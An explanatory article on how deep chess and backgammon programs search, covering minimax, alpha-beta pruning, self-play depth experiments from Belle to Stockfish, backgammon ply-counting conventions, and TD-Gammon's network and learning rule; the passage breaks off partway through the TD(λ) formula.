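# How far ahead game programs must look: search depth in chess, backgammon and the case of TD-Gammon

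## What does it mean to look ahead, and how is depth counted?

Programs that play board games choose their moves by combining search (working through positions that could arise later in the game) with evaluation (judging a position as it stands). They differ widely in how much they rely on each. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched every line of play about twelve moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, played almost as well as the best human backgammon players while searching only one to three moves deep, counted the same way.

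Depth is counted in plies. A ply is one move by one player. Chess players usually call a move by White plus Black's answer a single "move", so twelve plies are six moves. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on machine learning and guesses that it came from "play" or from the layers of plywood. Chess programs count the player's candidate move as ply 1 and the opponent's reply as ply 2. A forced mate in five moves therefore needs a depth of nine, because it takes five moves by the winner and four replies. In backgammon, a ply is one roll of the dice together with the play made with it.

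### Minimax search and the evaluation function

A chess program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without searching further. The simplest chess evaluation adds up the pieces on each side. Better ones also score features such as pawn structure and king safety, and Deep Blue's recognized roughly 8,000 patterns. TD-Gammon used its trained network as the evaluation function.

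Minimax search uses these scores to choose a move. It passes scores back up the tree of possible moves, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores below are in pawns, and higher is better for White.

| White's move | Score before any reply | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
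| A | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| B | +3 | −6 | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

A program that searches one ply plays B, which wins a knight. A program that searches two plies finds that Black's first reply to B captures White's queen. Black would choose that reply, so B is worth −6 and the program plays A instead. Both programs use the same evaluation function, but searching the second ply reveals that Black can capture the queen, which the function had missed.

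### What alpha-beta pruning saves

The number of positions to score grows exponentially with depth. If each position has *b* successors on average (the branching factor), a search of depth *d* has to score about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the result. In the tree above, once the program has scored A at +0.5 and found a reply to B worth −6, it can drop B, because Black's other replies cannot make B any better for White. The first reply to C, at −1, rules out C in the same way, so the program scores only five of the nine positions.

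The saving depends on luck or good guessing about the order in which to examine moves. If the program had examined B first, then A and C, it would have scored seven positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that, with perfect ordering, a search to depth *d* in a tree where every position has *b* successors scores *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 final positions, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. For the small tree that gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For large trees the rule of thumb is *b*^(*d*/2), so a perfectly ordered search gets about twice as deep as a full search for the same work.

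Chess has a branching factor of about 35, so a search of twelve plies without pruning covers 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, positions. With ideal pruning, the rule of thumb gives 35^6, or about 1.8 × 10^9, and the exact formula gives twice that. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). At that speed, searching the unpruned tree would take about 850 years, and searching the ideally pruned tree would take about half a minute by the exact formula.

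Real programs search trees close to the minimum size. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello. At deeply searched positions where a cutoff occurred, the first move tried caused it more than 90% of the time. Move ordering was worse near the bottom of the tree, where most of the positions are. Published figures for several chess programs put their trees at 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size. Programs also save work by storing positions they have already searched, since different move orders often lead to the same position. For chess at nine plies, this cut the minimal tree to a quarter of its size. Plaat and colleagues add that the usual "minimum" is too large, because a different refutation of a bad move might have needed a smaller search.

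### Why one chess program's ply is not another's

The searches described so far stop every line at the same depth, which works badly in chess. Suppose the last move of a line is a queen taking a protected pawn. A program that stops there counts the pawn it wins but not the queen it loses to the recapture. The standard remedy is quiescence search. At the end of the main search, the program keeps examining captures, and often checks and pawn promotions, until the position has settled enough to score.

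Even this does not remove what programmers call the horizon effect. Marsland gives an example in which a bishop is about to win Black's queen, and Black can delay the loss by putting four pawns in the bishop's way, one after another. Each pawn uses up two plies. An eight-ply search may end with four pawns gone and the queen still on the board, so the program evaluates the position as if the queen were safe.

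Extensions attack the same problem by searching forcing lines deeper than the rest. Deep Blue gave credit to a side for moves that had few sensible alternatives, and searched a line further once enough credit had built up along it. Campbell and colleagues examined two positions from the 1997 match on a smaller version of the machine and estimated that, at a nominal depth of 12, the longest lines ran to between 29 and 40 plies. The selective search typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width depth, the depth to which it examined every line, by two plies.

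Forward pruning discards moves that look poor without proving that they are, so unlike alpha-beta it can miss the move that a full search would choose. Marsland thought most such methods unreliable and advised against them, but chess programs have since come to rely heavily on them. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, discards most moves outright and searches many others to reduced depth. According to its documentation, version 15.1 has an effective branching factor of about 1.5 at a reported depth of 50. That makes about 6 × 10^8 positions, whereas a full-width search to 50 plies would need about 8 × 10^38 even with perfect move ordering. Because it prunes so heavily, Stockfish can miss a short forced mate that plain minimax would have found at a much lower depth.

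The depth a program reports is a nominal depth, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* entry defines as the number of half-moves that the search nominally looks ahead. Some lines fall short of it and others go well past it. In Stockfish the figure is a counter. The engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, and reports which round it has reached. According to Stockfish's *General terms*, this figure has "no simple connection to the actual depth searched". Deep Blue's 12 was a minimum for every line and Stockfish's 50 is not, so the difference of 38 does not measure how much further Stockfish looks.

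### Dice and expectimax search

In backgammon the players roll two dice before each play, so a program looking ahead has to allow for the possible rolls. Expectimax search does this by adding chance nodes to the minimax tree. At a player's turn the program takes the best score for that player, as before. At a chance node it takes the average over the rolls, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bold play leaves a checker where the opponent can hit it with any roll containing a 1, which is 11 of the 36 equally likely rolls. If the position is worth −0.4 points after a hit and +0.3 otherwise, the bold play is worth (11 × −0.4 + 25 × 0.3) / 36, or about +0.09. A safe play worth +0.10 whatever the opponent rolls is slightly better.

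Pruning is harder in games with dice, because one bad roll does not refute a play. Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, showed that a program can still prune if it knows the highest and lowest possible scores. For example, if scores run from 0 to 10 and the first two of four equally likely outcomes score 5 and 3, the average must lie between 2 and 7. If the player already has a move worth 7, the program can skip the other two outcomes. Ballard's basic method saved 25 to 30% of the work in shallow trees. An improved version, which first briefly searches beneath each outcome, saved more than half with moves in random order and about nine-tenths with the best order.

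The dice also make the tree much wider. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls, since 3-1 and 1-3 are the same. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the average number of legal plays per roll at about 20. The player already knows the current roll, so the first ply has only about 20 positions. Every further ply multiplies the number by about 21 × 20 = 420.

| Depth in plies | Backgammon positions | Chess positions (*b* = 35) |
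|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 8,400 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 42,875 |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 million |

These figures are for searches without pruning. A four-ply search in chess examines fewer positions than a three-ply search in backgammon, and a twelve-ply search in backgammon would examine about 10^30. Tesauro concluded that deep search, which had worked in chess, was not feasible in backgammon, even on the fastest computers of the time.

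### Rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search

A rollout reaches much further into the game because it doesn't try to cover every possibility. The program plays a position out to the end many times with random dice, using some fixed player for both sides, and averages the results. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which reports experiments from the 1990s, compare the time each method takes. A full search to depth *D* takes time proportional to *B*^*D*, where *B* is the branching factor, while *N* simulated games take time proportional to *N* × *B* × *D*. The simulations still require a lot of computation, because competing plays often differ by only about 0.01 points and telling them apart takes 10,000 or more games per play. A truncated rollout saves time by stopping after several steps and applying the evaluation function to the position reached.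 In both versions, the fixed player chooses one move each turn and never compares the lines that would follow from the alternatives, so a 25-ply rollout is not equivalent to a 25-ply search.

Monte Carlo tree search also runs many simulations, but it uses the results of each one to choose the moves to explore in the next. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, scores it with a rollout or a network, and updates the average scores of all the moves that led there. After a few thousand simulations, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere. Such a tree has no single depth, so a program can report an average, a maximum or something else. On the discussion group of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that searches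 this way, Romano (2019) asked in *Depth used from LC0 vs depth of Stockfish* whether Leela's depth was just Stockfish's depth counted in full moves. Another member, Jonathan Rosenthal, replied that the two numbers were in no way comparable.

### How backgammon programs count plies

Backgammon programs also count depth in different ways, and a difference of one ply matters because the depths are so small. A program can choose a move by trying each legal play, applying its evaluation function to the resulting positions and picking the best. Tesauro and Galperin call this "1-ply search, i.e., no lookahead". The commercial program Snowie uses the same count, and so does eXtreme Gammon, which describes 1-ply as the direct output of its network. *The depth to search and plies*, a section of the manual for the free program GNU Backgammon, calls the same procedure 0-ply.

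GNU Backgammon's *What are Plies?* suggests that the counts differ because Snowie's plies seem to describe choosing a play, so the play itself is the first ply, while GNU's describe evaluating a position after the play has been made. Both counts make sense, but the developers did not always agree on this. In the mailing-list exchange *GNU Backgammon overview/background*, Hauk (2003) called GNU's usage unusual by the standards of AI research, and Øystein Johansen answered that most chess engines counted as GNU did and that Snowie was the exception. Hauk also described a third method, which counts levels of the search tree and treats each set of dice rolls as a separate level.

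| What the program examines | Tesauro, Snowie, eXtreme Gammon, BGBlitz | GNU Backgammon | Levels of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plays with the current roll | 1-ply | 0-ply | 1 |
| Also the opponent's rolls and replies | 2-ply | 1-ply | 3 |
| Also its own next rolls and plays | 3-ply | 2-ply | 5 |

The web article *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, which summarizes tests by Michael Depreli, avoids the problem by listing lookahead in a separate column. It gives 3-ply eXtreme Gammon, Snowie and BGBlitz the same lookahead as 2-ply GNU Backgammon, which is 2. TD-Gammon's "one to three plies" are counted as in eXtreme Gammon, Snowie and BGBlitz, and as in chess. At its lowest setting, TD-Gammon therefore did not examine the opponent's replies.

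### Measuring what depth is worth

Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which predicts a player's score from the difference between the two players' ratings. A player who leads by *D* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Draws reduce the measured difference. Stockfish's documentation describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. According to the same page, ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, so it is safer to rely on a gain measured within one experiment than on the difference between two published ratings.

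Backgammon players more often use equity, the number of points a position is worth on average. A plain win counts 1 point, a gammon (a win before the loser has taken any checkers off the board) counts 2, and the rare backgammon counts 3. Players can multiply these values by raising the stakes with the doubling cube. Without the cube, a player who wins 45% of games plainly and 15% by a gammon, and loses 30% plainly and 10% by a gammon, has an equity of 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.25 points.

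Equity loss is how much a player gives up by not making the best play, usually averaged over many decisions. Tesauro and Galperin measured it on about 800 test positions in which they had rolled out every legal play. A player choosing at random lost 0.330 points per decision, and they estimated that the world's best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006. Over around 25 decisions a game, the human losses would add up to more than a tenth of a point. The measure depends on the accuracy of the rollouts, and the program that plays them makes errors of its own.

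eXtreme Gammon's *Search interval* gives the cost of forward pruning in both units. By default the program carries at most eight plays to the second ply and four to the third. Its developers compared this with a version that took as many as 32 plays all the way to the third ply. Over 11,406 games the default setting gave up 0.0034 points per game, or about 3 Elo points on a backgammon scale, and ran five times as fast. With the better evaluation function of the program's second version, the cost fell to about 1 Elo point.

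## How deep must a chess program search to match the best players?

Ken Thompson pioneered measuring how much extra search depth improves a chess program's play. At Bell Laboratories in 1977, he and Joe Condon built Belle, a dedicated chess machine that later became world computer champion. Thompson then had Belle play against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. Both copies used the same evaluation function, so any real difference in strength came from depth.

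### Belle and the forecast of twelve plies

Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, consisted of 20-game matches between copies of a chess program searching to depths of 3 to 8 plies. The four-ply copy scored 16 points out of 20 (80%) against the three-ply copy, a lead of about 240 Elo points. The five-ply copy scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply copy, a lead of about 170. Heinz (2000) reviewed these early matches in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* before running a far larger experiment, and gave the average lead as 246 points per ply.

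This agreed well with a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Monroe Newborn, who had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. Each extra ply made Belle's search about 5.5 times as large, close to the factor of 5.9 (the square root of 35) that ideal alpha-beta pruning would give in chess. A factor of 5.5 is about two and a half doublings, so by Newborn's rule one ply should add about 250 points.

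In a second experiment, Condon and Thompson played copies of the program against each other at every pair of depths from 4 to 9 plies, again with 20 games per pair. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points, and the deeper copies gained less than the rule predicted.

On the international rating scale, 2200 is the usual threshold for a master and 2500 is required for the grandmaster title, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785 and Kasparov at 2851. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled that Belle searched eight full plies and played at "probably 2300". He also recalled rough calculations from the early 1980s suggesting that a program searching around 12 or 13 plies would be world class and would compete for the title, though it might not win.

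Thompson must have expected the gains to shrink. At 250 points per ply, a program rated 2300 at eight plies would reach 2800 at ten plies and 3300 at twelve. To reach Fischer's level at 12 or 13 plies, it would need to gain only about 100 to 120 points per ply. Thompson said that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but that Belle was still on the steep part, so nobody could tell where.

The matches were also too short to show much about the shape of the curve. Heinz gives the standard error of a score *w* over *n* games as √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*). A score of 75% over 20 games has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily lie between 56% and 94%, which corresponds to a lead of between 40 and 480 Elo points.

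### HiTech, LoTech and the value of knowledge

Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University doubted that depth alone would produce a world champion. In 1988 their machine, HiTech, became the first that observers recognized as playing above 2400. For an experiment published in 1990, they made a simpler version called LoTech. Its evaluation function covered material, the centrality of the pieces and pawn structure, but left out king safety and HiTech's other specific knowledge. Both programs played at every depth from 4 to 9 plies, and each of the twelve versions played 16 games against each of the others.

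Arsenault (1999), in *Suggested chess experiment*, asked a Usenet group about matches of this kind, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, typed out the results. The table gives HiTech's score out of 16 against LoTech searching to the same depth or deeper. Hyatt's copy has a few typing errors, but the correct figure for seven-ply HiTech against nine-ply LoTech can be worked out from the row total.

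| HiTech's depth | LoTech at the same depth | LoTech one ply deeper | LoTech two plies deeper | LoTech three plies deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 10.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 11 | 7.5 | – |
| 8 | 13.5 | 14 | – | – |
| 9 | 13.5 | – | – | – |

When HiTech searched four plies, its extra knowledge was worth one ply, since LoTech scored evenly against it by searching five. At six plies, the knowledge was worth between two and three. HiTech's score against a LoTech searching one ply deeper rose steadily from 8 out of 16 to 14 as the programs searched deeper. Any single score could be off by about two points by chance, but chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

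Berliner and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters more once a program is "tactically sufficient", meaning that it searches deeply enough to avoid most short-term blunders. A shallow program loses pieces however well it evaluates pawn structure. Once both sides stop losing pieces, the one that evaluates quiet positions better starts to win. The experiment favored knowledge by fixing the search depth. In a timed game, a more elaborate evaluation function takes longer to compute, which can reduce how deeply the program searches.

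The group then predicted that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to world championship play in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other developers of a rival machine, Deep Thought, published the opposite forecast the same year. They expected a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, and some lines going beyond 30, to reach a rating of 3400.

### Deep Blue tests the forecasts

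Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. The length of the game mattered, because grandmasters had been losing to programs at blitz chess since 1977, as Hsu (1999) points out in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. Part of the Deep Thought team later moved to IBM and developed Deep Blue.

Hsu's slides on the project plot rating against search depth, starting with Belle at four to eight plies, and mark a target zone for Deep Blue above Kasparov's rating. But Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* also gives a reason to doubt that speed would be enough. Deep Thought played like a grandmaster in tournaments, where it met each opponent once, but not in matches, where a strong human could find its weaknesses over several games and keep exploiting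 them.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and handed positions to the others, which searched a few plies further and left the last few plies to the chips. At its average speed in long searches, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. In that time, it completed a full-width search to an average depth of 12.2 plies. It beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, though he could examine only a tiny fraction as many positions.

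Thompson's forecast of 12 or 13 plies was therefore about right. But Deep Blue, the machine that fulfilled it, did more than search four plies deeper than Belle. It also had a far more detailed evaluation function and devoted much of its search to forcing lines. Without that selective search, the same hardware would have examined every line to about 14 plies.

The team called its method of choosing lines "dual credit with delayed extensions". It works roughly as follows.

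1. While searching, the program looks for moves that a player more or less has to make. A move earns credit if it is much better than every alternative, and less credit if there are two or three good moves. A player who has only one legal move, usually to escape check, earns the most. Threats also earn credit. To detect one, the program lets a player pass and checks whether that player then quickly loses something.
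2. Credit comes in fractions of a ply, and the program keeps separate totals for White and Black along each line.
3. Nothing happens until one player's total reaches a set limit. The program then exchanges some of that credit for extra depth on this line, and takes the same amount from the other player's total, if there is that much to take.

Suppose, for illustration, that each forced reply earns Black half a ply and the limit is two plies. One forced recapture in an otherwise quiet line does not extend the search. If White gives a long series of checks and Black has only one good answer to each, Black reaches the limit at the fourth answer and the program searches deeper. The delay keeps the search from growing at every isolated forced move, and the deduction keeps both players from getting extra depth for the same sequence.

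After Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov, by 4 points to 2, in 1996, the team still considered its search acceptable. They spent most of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning a new evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and some of the additions dealt with problems that had shown up against Kasparov. They also more than doubled the number of chips, but average speed rose only from about 100 million positions a second to 126 million. By Newborn's rule, that increase is worth about 30 rating points. If Deep Blue really was much stronger in 1997, most of the gain must have come from something other than speed.

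Six games are too few to settle whether it was. Regan tried to learn more from the games by rating the individual moves against the choices of a later program, Rybka 3. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, give or take about 200 points. Kasparov played at about 2600 in both matches, which is hard to reconcile with his comfortable win in the first. The method measures agreement with Rybka and gives a player no credit for setting difficult problems. Still, both figures for Deep Blue are around world championship level and far below 3400.

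Neither of the 1990 forecasts was very accurate, and Regan places Deep Blue between them. Search depth took Deep Blue further than Berliner's group had expected, although its developers also added a great deal of knowledge. The other forecast seems too optimistic, because 12 plies with long extensions produced a player roughly equal to Kasparov, and two or three more plies seem unlikely to have added 600 rating points.

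### Why each extra ply adds less

Heinz estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to show the flattening, but earlier researchers had played only 16 to 80 per pairing at fixed depths. Heinz therefore ran seven matches between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, with 1,050 to 3,000 games in each. In every match, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other, and the nominal depths ranged from 5 to 12. The copies played each randomly chosen opening twice, switching colors for the second game.

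The six-ply copy scored 71% against the five-ply copy, a lead of 159 rating points, while the twelve-ply copy scored 62% against the eleven-ply copy, a lead of 84. Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that the advantage of an extra ply was smaller at depths of 9 to 12 than at depths of 6 to 8. Haworth (2003) later recalculated the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had thought.

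*Experiments*, a web page of computer-chess tests, reports a series of matches with newer versions of two other programs, Stockfish and ProDeo. Stockfish 9 dates from 2018, and ProDeo is an older and less selective program. The table gives the gain in Elo points from adding one ply.

| Starting depth | Fritz 6 | ProDeo 2.2 | Stockfish 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 340 | 20 |
| 4 | – | 244 | 150 |
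| 5 | 159 | 209 | 191 |
| 6 | 169 | 187 | 207 |
| 8 | 118 | 142 | 254 |
| 10 | 101 | 134 | 170 |
| 11 | 84 | 91 | 136 |
| 14 | – | 76 | 70 |
| 20 | – | – | 29 |
| 25 | – | – | 31 |

Stockfish 9 gained about 1,360 points between depths 8 and 20, but only about 310 between depths 20 and 30. The figures beyond depth 27 are rough because each is based on only 100 games. The gains at the start of the Stockfish column are low because Stockfish prunes so much in its first few rounds that an extra ply of nominal depth adds little real search.

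Draws explain much of the flattening. In Heinz's matches, the shallower copy won about 11% of the games at almost every depth. As search depth increased, the deeper copy's wins fell from 56% to 36%, and draws rose from 31% to 52%. Both copies made fewer losing mistakes, so the deeper one had fewer chances to win.

Regan uses this to argue that chess ratings have a ceiling. Suppose a strong program can draw half its games against any opponent, including a perfect player, and loses the rest. It scores 25% against the perfect player, which corresponds to a rating about 190 points lower. No player, however deeply it searched, could then earn a rating more than about 190 points above the program's by playing against it. Nobody knows the true share of draws, but it has clearly been rising. In computer games at fast time controls, *Experiments* found 44% draws among programs rated above 2800 and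 67% among those above 3400.

Deeper searches continue to change which move a program chooses, even as the rating gains shrink. Newborn had proposed counting how often a program switches to a new best move when it searches another ply. In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn ran Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions and found that it switched about 15 to 17% of the time from ply 9 onward. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with another program, DarkThought, at depths of up to 16 plies.

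J. Renze Steenhuisen later used Crafty to search thousands of positions to 20 plies, and did find that the chance of finding a new best move fell exponentially with depth. It fell faster in positions near the end of the game. A change of move is only an indirect sign of strength, because the new move may be barely better than the old one.

### What rating does a given depth buy?

The self-play matches measure only differences between copies of one program, so their results must be tied to human ratings to show what depth matches the best players. Diogo Ferreira did this for Houdini, one of the strongest engines of the early 2010s. In about 24,000 games between copies searching to different depths, Ferreira found that an extra ply added about 142 rating points at depth 6 and 66 at depth 20. On the human scale, Houdini reached grandmaster strength, 2500, at around depth 14 or 15, and 2894,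 slightly above Kasparov's peak, at depth 20.

Extending a straight line from depth 20 gives reasonable estimates at nearby depths but poor ones further away. At 66 points per ply, Houdini would reach 2500 at depth 14 and would still be rated 1970 at depth 6. But Ferreira's games show larger gains at low depth. If the gain per ply falls evenly from 142 to 66 points as depth increases, Houdini would reach 2500 at about depth 15, but its rating at depth 6 would drop to about 1440. The line also predicts a rating of about 3550 at depth 30, but Stockfish 9 gained less than half as much from depth 20 to 30 as the line predicts.

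Ferreira's scale holds only for Houdini. At depth 12, Houdini would be rated between 2200 and 2370, which is master strength, yet Deep Blue played Kasparov at that depth. *Experiments* reports matches between ProDeo and Stockfish 8 at equal nominal depth. ProDeo is much weaker under normal conditions, but it won every match from depth 2 to depth 9 and scored 92% at depth 4. Stockfish took the lead at depth 10 and scored 70% at depth 12. Stockfish needs much less computation per ply than ProDeo, but this doesn't help it when both programs search to the same depth.

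All these experiments share another weakness of self-play. A copy that searches one ply deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a little more, and it has all the same evaluation errors, so it can win consistently by exploiting small tactical oversights. A human grandmaster or a different program can steer for positions that the evaluation function misjudges, where another ply may not help. The early history suggests that self-play does exaggerate the benefit of deeper search. Extending Belle's gains of over 200 points per ply from 2300 at eight plies would put a twelve-ply program at 3100 or more, but Deep Blue was far below that, even with a better evaluation function and long extensions.

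### Grandmaster strength from far fewer positions

Deep Blue's speed turned out to be more than a program needs to match the best players. Hsu thought that even one of its chips, searching 2.5 million positions a second, played like a strong grandmaster, which usually means a rating above 2600. The full machine was about 50 times faster. At 100 rating points per doubling of speed, that should be worth over 550 points, which would put the single chip below 2300. Either doublings were worth much less by then, or the full machine wasted much of its speed. Both are likely, the second because processors searching different parts of a tree in parallel do work that a single processor would avoid.

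Programs on ordinary computers soon caught up with Deep Blue. Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 points to 2 in 2006. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a Buenos Aires tournament that included grandmasters. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than one six-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Regan estimates the quality of its moves at 2905, give or take 165, which is indistinguishable from Deep Blue's. The tournament result is less impressive than Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, because he puts Pocket Fritz's opponents at only about 2250.

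This was due mostly to better software, not faster hardware. Regan describes a 2014 experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. By Newborn's rule, the older engine's speed advantage was worth more than 500 points, but a decade of software improvements outweighed it.

Two techniques account for much of the improvement in search. The first, late move reductions, works because a good program usually considers its best moves early. It searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest to perhaps three or four plies less, then searches a later move again at full depth if it scores surprisingly well. The second, null-move pruning, lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the position is still good enough to cause a cutoff, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching there.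 This assumption fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the position worse, but zugzwang is rare outside endgames.

According to Regan, alpha-beta pruning alone can at best limit the tree's growth to a factor of about six per ply, and late move reductions can cut that to below two. In the forum thread *When does a chess engine blow up?*, a user reported that Stockfish 1.7, an early version, reached depth 20 from the opening position after searching 23 million positions and depth 27 after 521 million. The search to depth 20 covered about a thousandth as many positions as Deep Blue examined in three minutes.

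An extra ply that takes so little time to search also adds less strength. When jack512 asked in *Computer Chess Strength* whether Thompson's old estimates still held, Hyatt replied that an extra ply was now worth about 50 rating points, because a more selective search adds errors along with depth. Doubling a program's time was still worth 50 to 70 points. The gain from extra time depends on how much the program already has. In the *Experiments* matches, doubling Stockfish 9's time added 109 points in games at 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only about 45 at 20 minutes for 40 moves.

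Evaluation also improved. Since 2020, Stockfish has scored positions with a small neural network designed so that the program can quickly update most of its calculations after each move instead of starting again. AlphaZero relied more heavily on a network and searched far fewer positions, but Stockfish still examines huge numbers of them. Better evaluation and better pruning both let Stockfish play equally well with less computation. Stockfish 17, released in 2024, needed at most a sixth of the time that version 14 took to analyze a game equally well.

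Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17. Stockfish 19, released on September 5, 2026 with a new network, gained up to 44 more. Beyond depth 20, Stockfish 9 had to search one or two plies deeper for a gain of that size. The fixed-depth matches with Stockfish 9 were played before Stockfish adopted neural evaluation, so they are a poor guide to how well the current version plays at low depth.

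## How did TD-Gammon play so well with so little lookahead?

Deep search made chess programs strong, but backgammon's game tree grows too fast for it. *A Parallel Network that Learns Backgammon*, which Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1989, notes that most backgammon programs and most people look only one or two plies ahead and otherwise depend on judgment. A strong program therefore needed a very good evaluation function. Before TD-Gammon, programmers tried to build one from human expertise.

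### BKG and Neurogammon

The best backgammon program of the 1970s was Hans Berliner's BKG. In *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, Berliner (1977) put the game's branching factor above 800 and ruled out tree search. Chess programs of the time evaluated between 5,000 and 2 million positions for each move, so their programmers left out any feature that took long to compute. Because BKG did not search, it evaluated only the positions it could reach with the current roll, and Berliner could use a slower, more detailed evaluation function.

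BKG calculated the chance that the opponent would hit each exposed checker. It used a table showing how many rolls would let a checker escape from each possible blockade. For the end of the game, it had tables giving the probability of taking all the checkers off in one roll, two rolls and so on.

Combining these features was harder than computing them. A single weighted sum did not work well, because the value of a feature depends on the rest of the position. Berliner therefore divided positions into classes and gave each class its own formula. BKG improved, but handled the borders between classes badly. If the normal plan led into a different class and involved a brief risk, BKG delayed it as long as it had a safe alternative. To address this, Berliner had BKG pick the best play within each class and then compare those plays by their expected results.

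Berliner tested an earlier version, without this remedy, on 74 problems from an intermediate-level book. It scored 47%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the plausible answers. It solved all five problems about pure races at the end of the game but fewer than a third of those about timing, which require a player to foresee when a good position will deteriorate. In 1979, BKG beat the reigning world champion in a short match. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who later studied TD-Gammon closely, estimated that BKG would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against players of that class, so it must have been lucky to win.

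Neurogammon, which Tesauro wrote in the late 1980s, used neural networks in place of formulas. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained the networks to score the play he had chosen above the other legal plays. Their inputs included the number of checkers on each point and hand-made features for concepts such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but it was only a strong intermediate player. A network trained this way also picks up the mistakes of the player it learns from, and Tesauro pointed out that experts had abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them had held 20 years earlier.

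### The network

TD-Gammon had no teacher. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, describes the first version, later known as TD-Gammon 0.0. Its network had 198 inputs, which described the board and nothing else:

- Four inputs described White's checkers on each of the 24 points, and four more described Black's, which makes 192. Three of the four distinguished between one, two and three checkers, and the last one counted any beyond three. The distinction between one and two matters because a player can hit a lone checker but cannot land on a point that two checkers hold.
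- The other six gave the number of checkers each side had on the bar (where they wait to re-enter after a hit), the number each side had already taken off, and whose turn it was.

Each input fed into 40 hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *x*, and outputs 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Four output units combined the hidden units' values in the same way to estimate the probabilities of a plain win for White (*p*₁), a gammon for White (*p*₂), a plain win for Black (*p*₃) and a gammon for Black (*p*₄). Tesauro left out backgammons because they are rare. White's equity is then *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ − *p*₃ − 2*p*₄. Such a network has about 8,000 weights, which store everything it learns about backgammon.

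The program chose each play with a one-ply search, taking the move that led to the position with the highest equity for its side.

### The learning rule

A normal game lasts 50 to 60 plies, and the result comes only at the end. It is hard to tell which of those plays deserve the credit or blame. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by moving the network's estimate for each position toward its estimate for the next one. The later estimate should usually be more accurate, because by then the players have rolled the dice again and made another play. The particular method, which Richard Sutton devised and called TD(λ), changes the weights after each play as follows:

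*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) × Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*ₖ, summing over *k* = 1 to *t*

- *w*ₜ is the set of weights at step *t* of the game, and *w*ₜ₊₁ is the set after the change.
- *Y*ₜ is the network's output for position *t*, and *Y*ₜ₊₁ is its output for the next position. The rule applies to each of the four outputs separately, and the program adds up the four changes.
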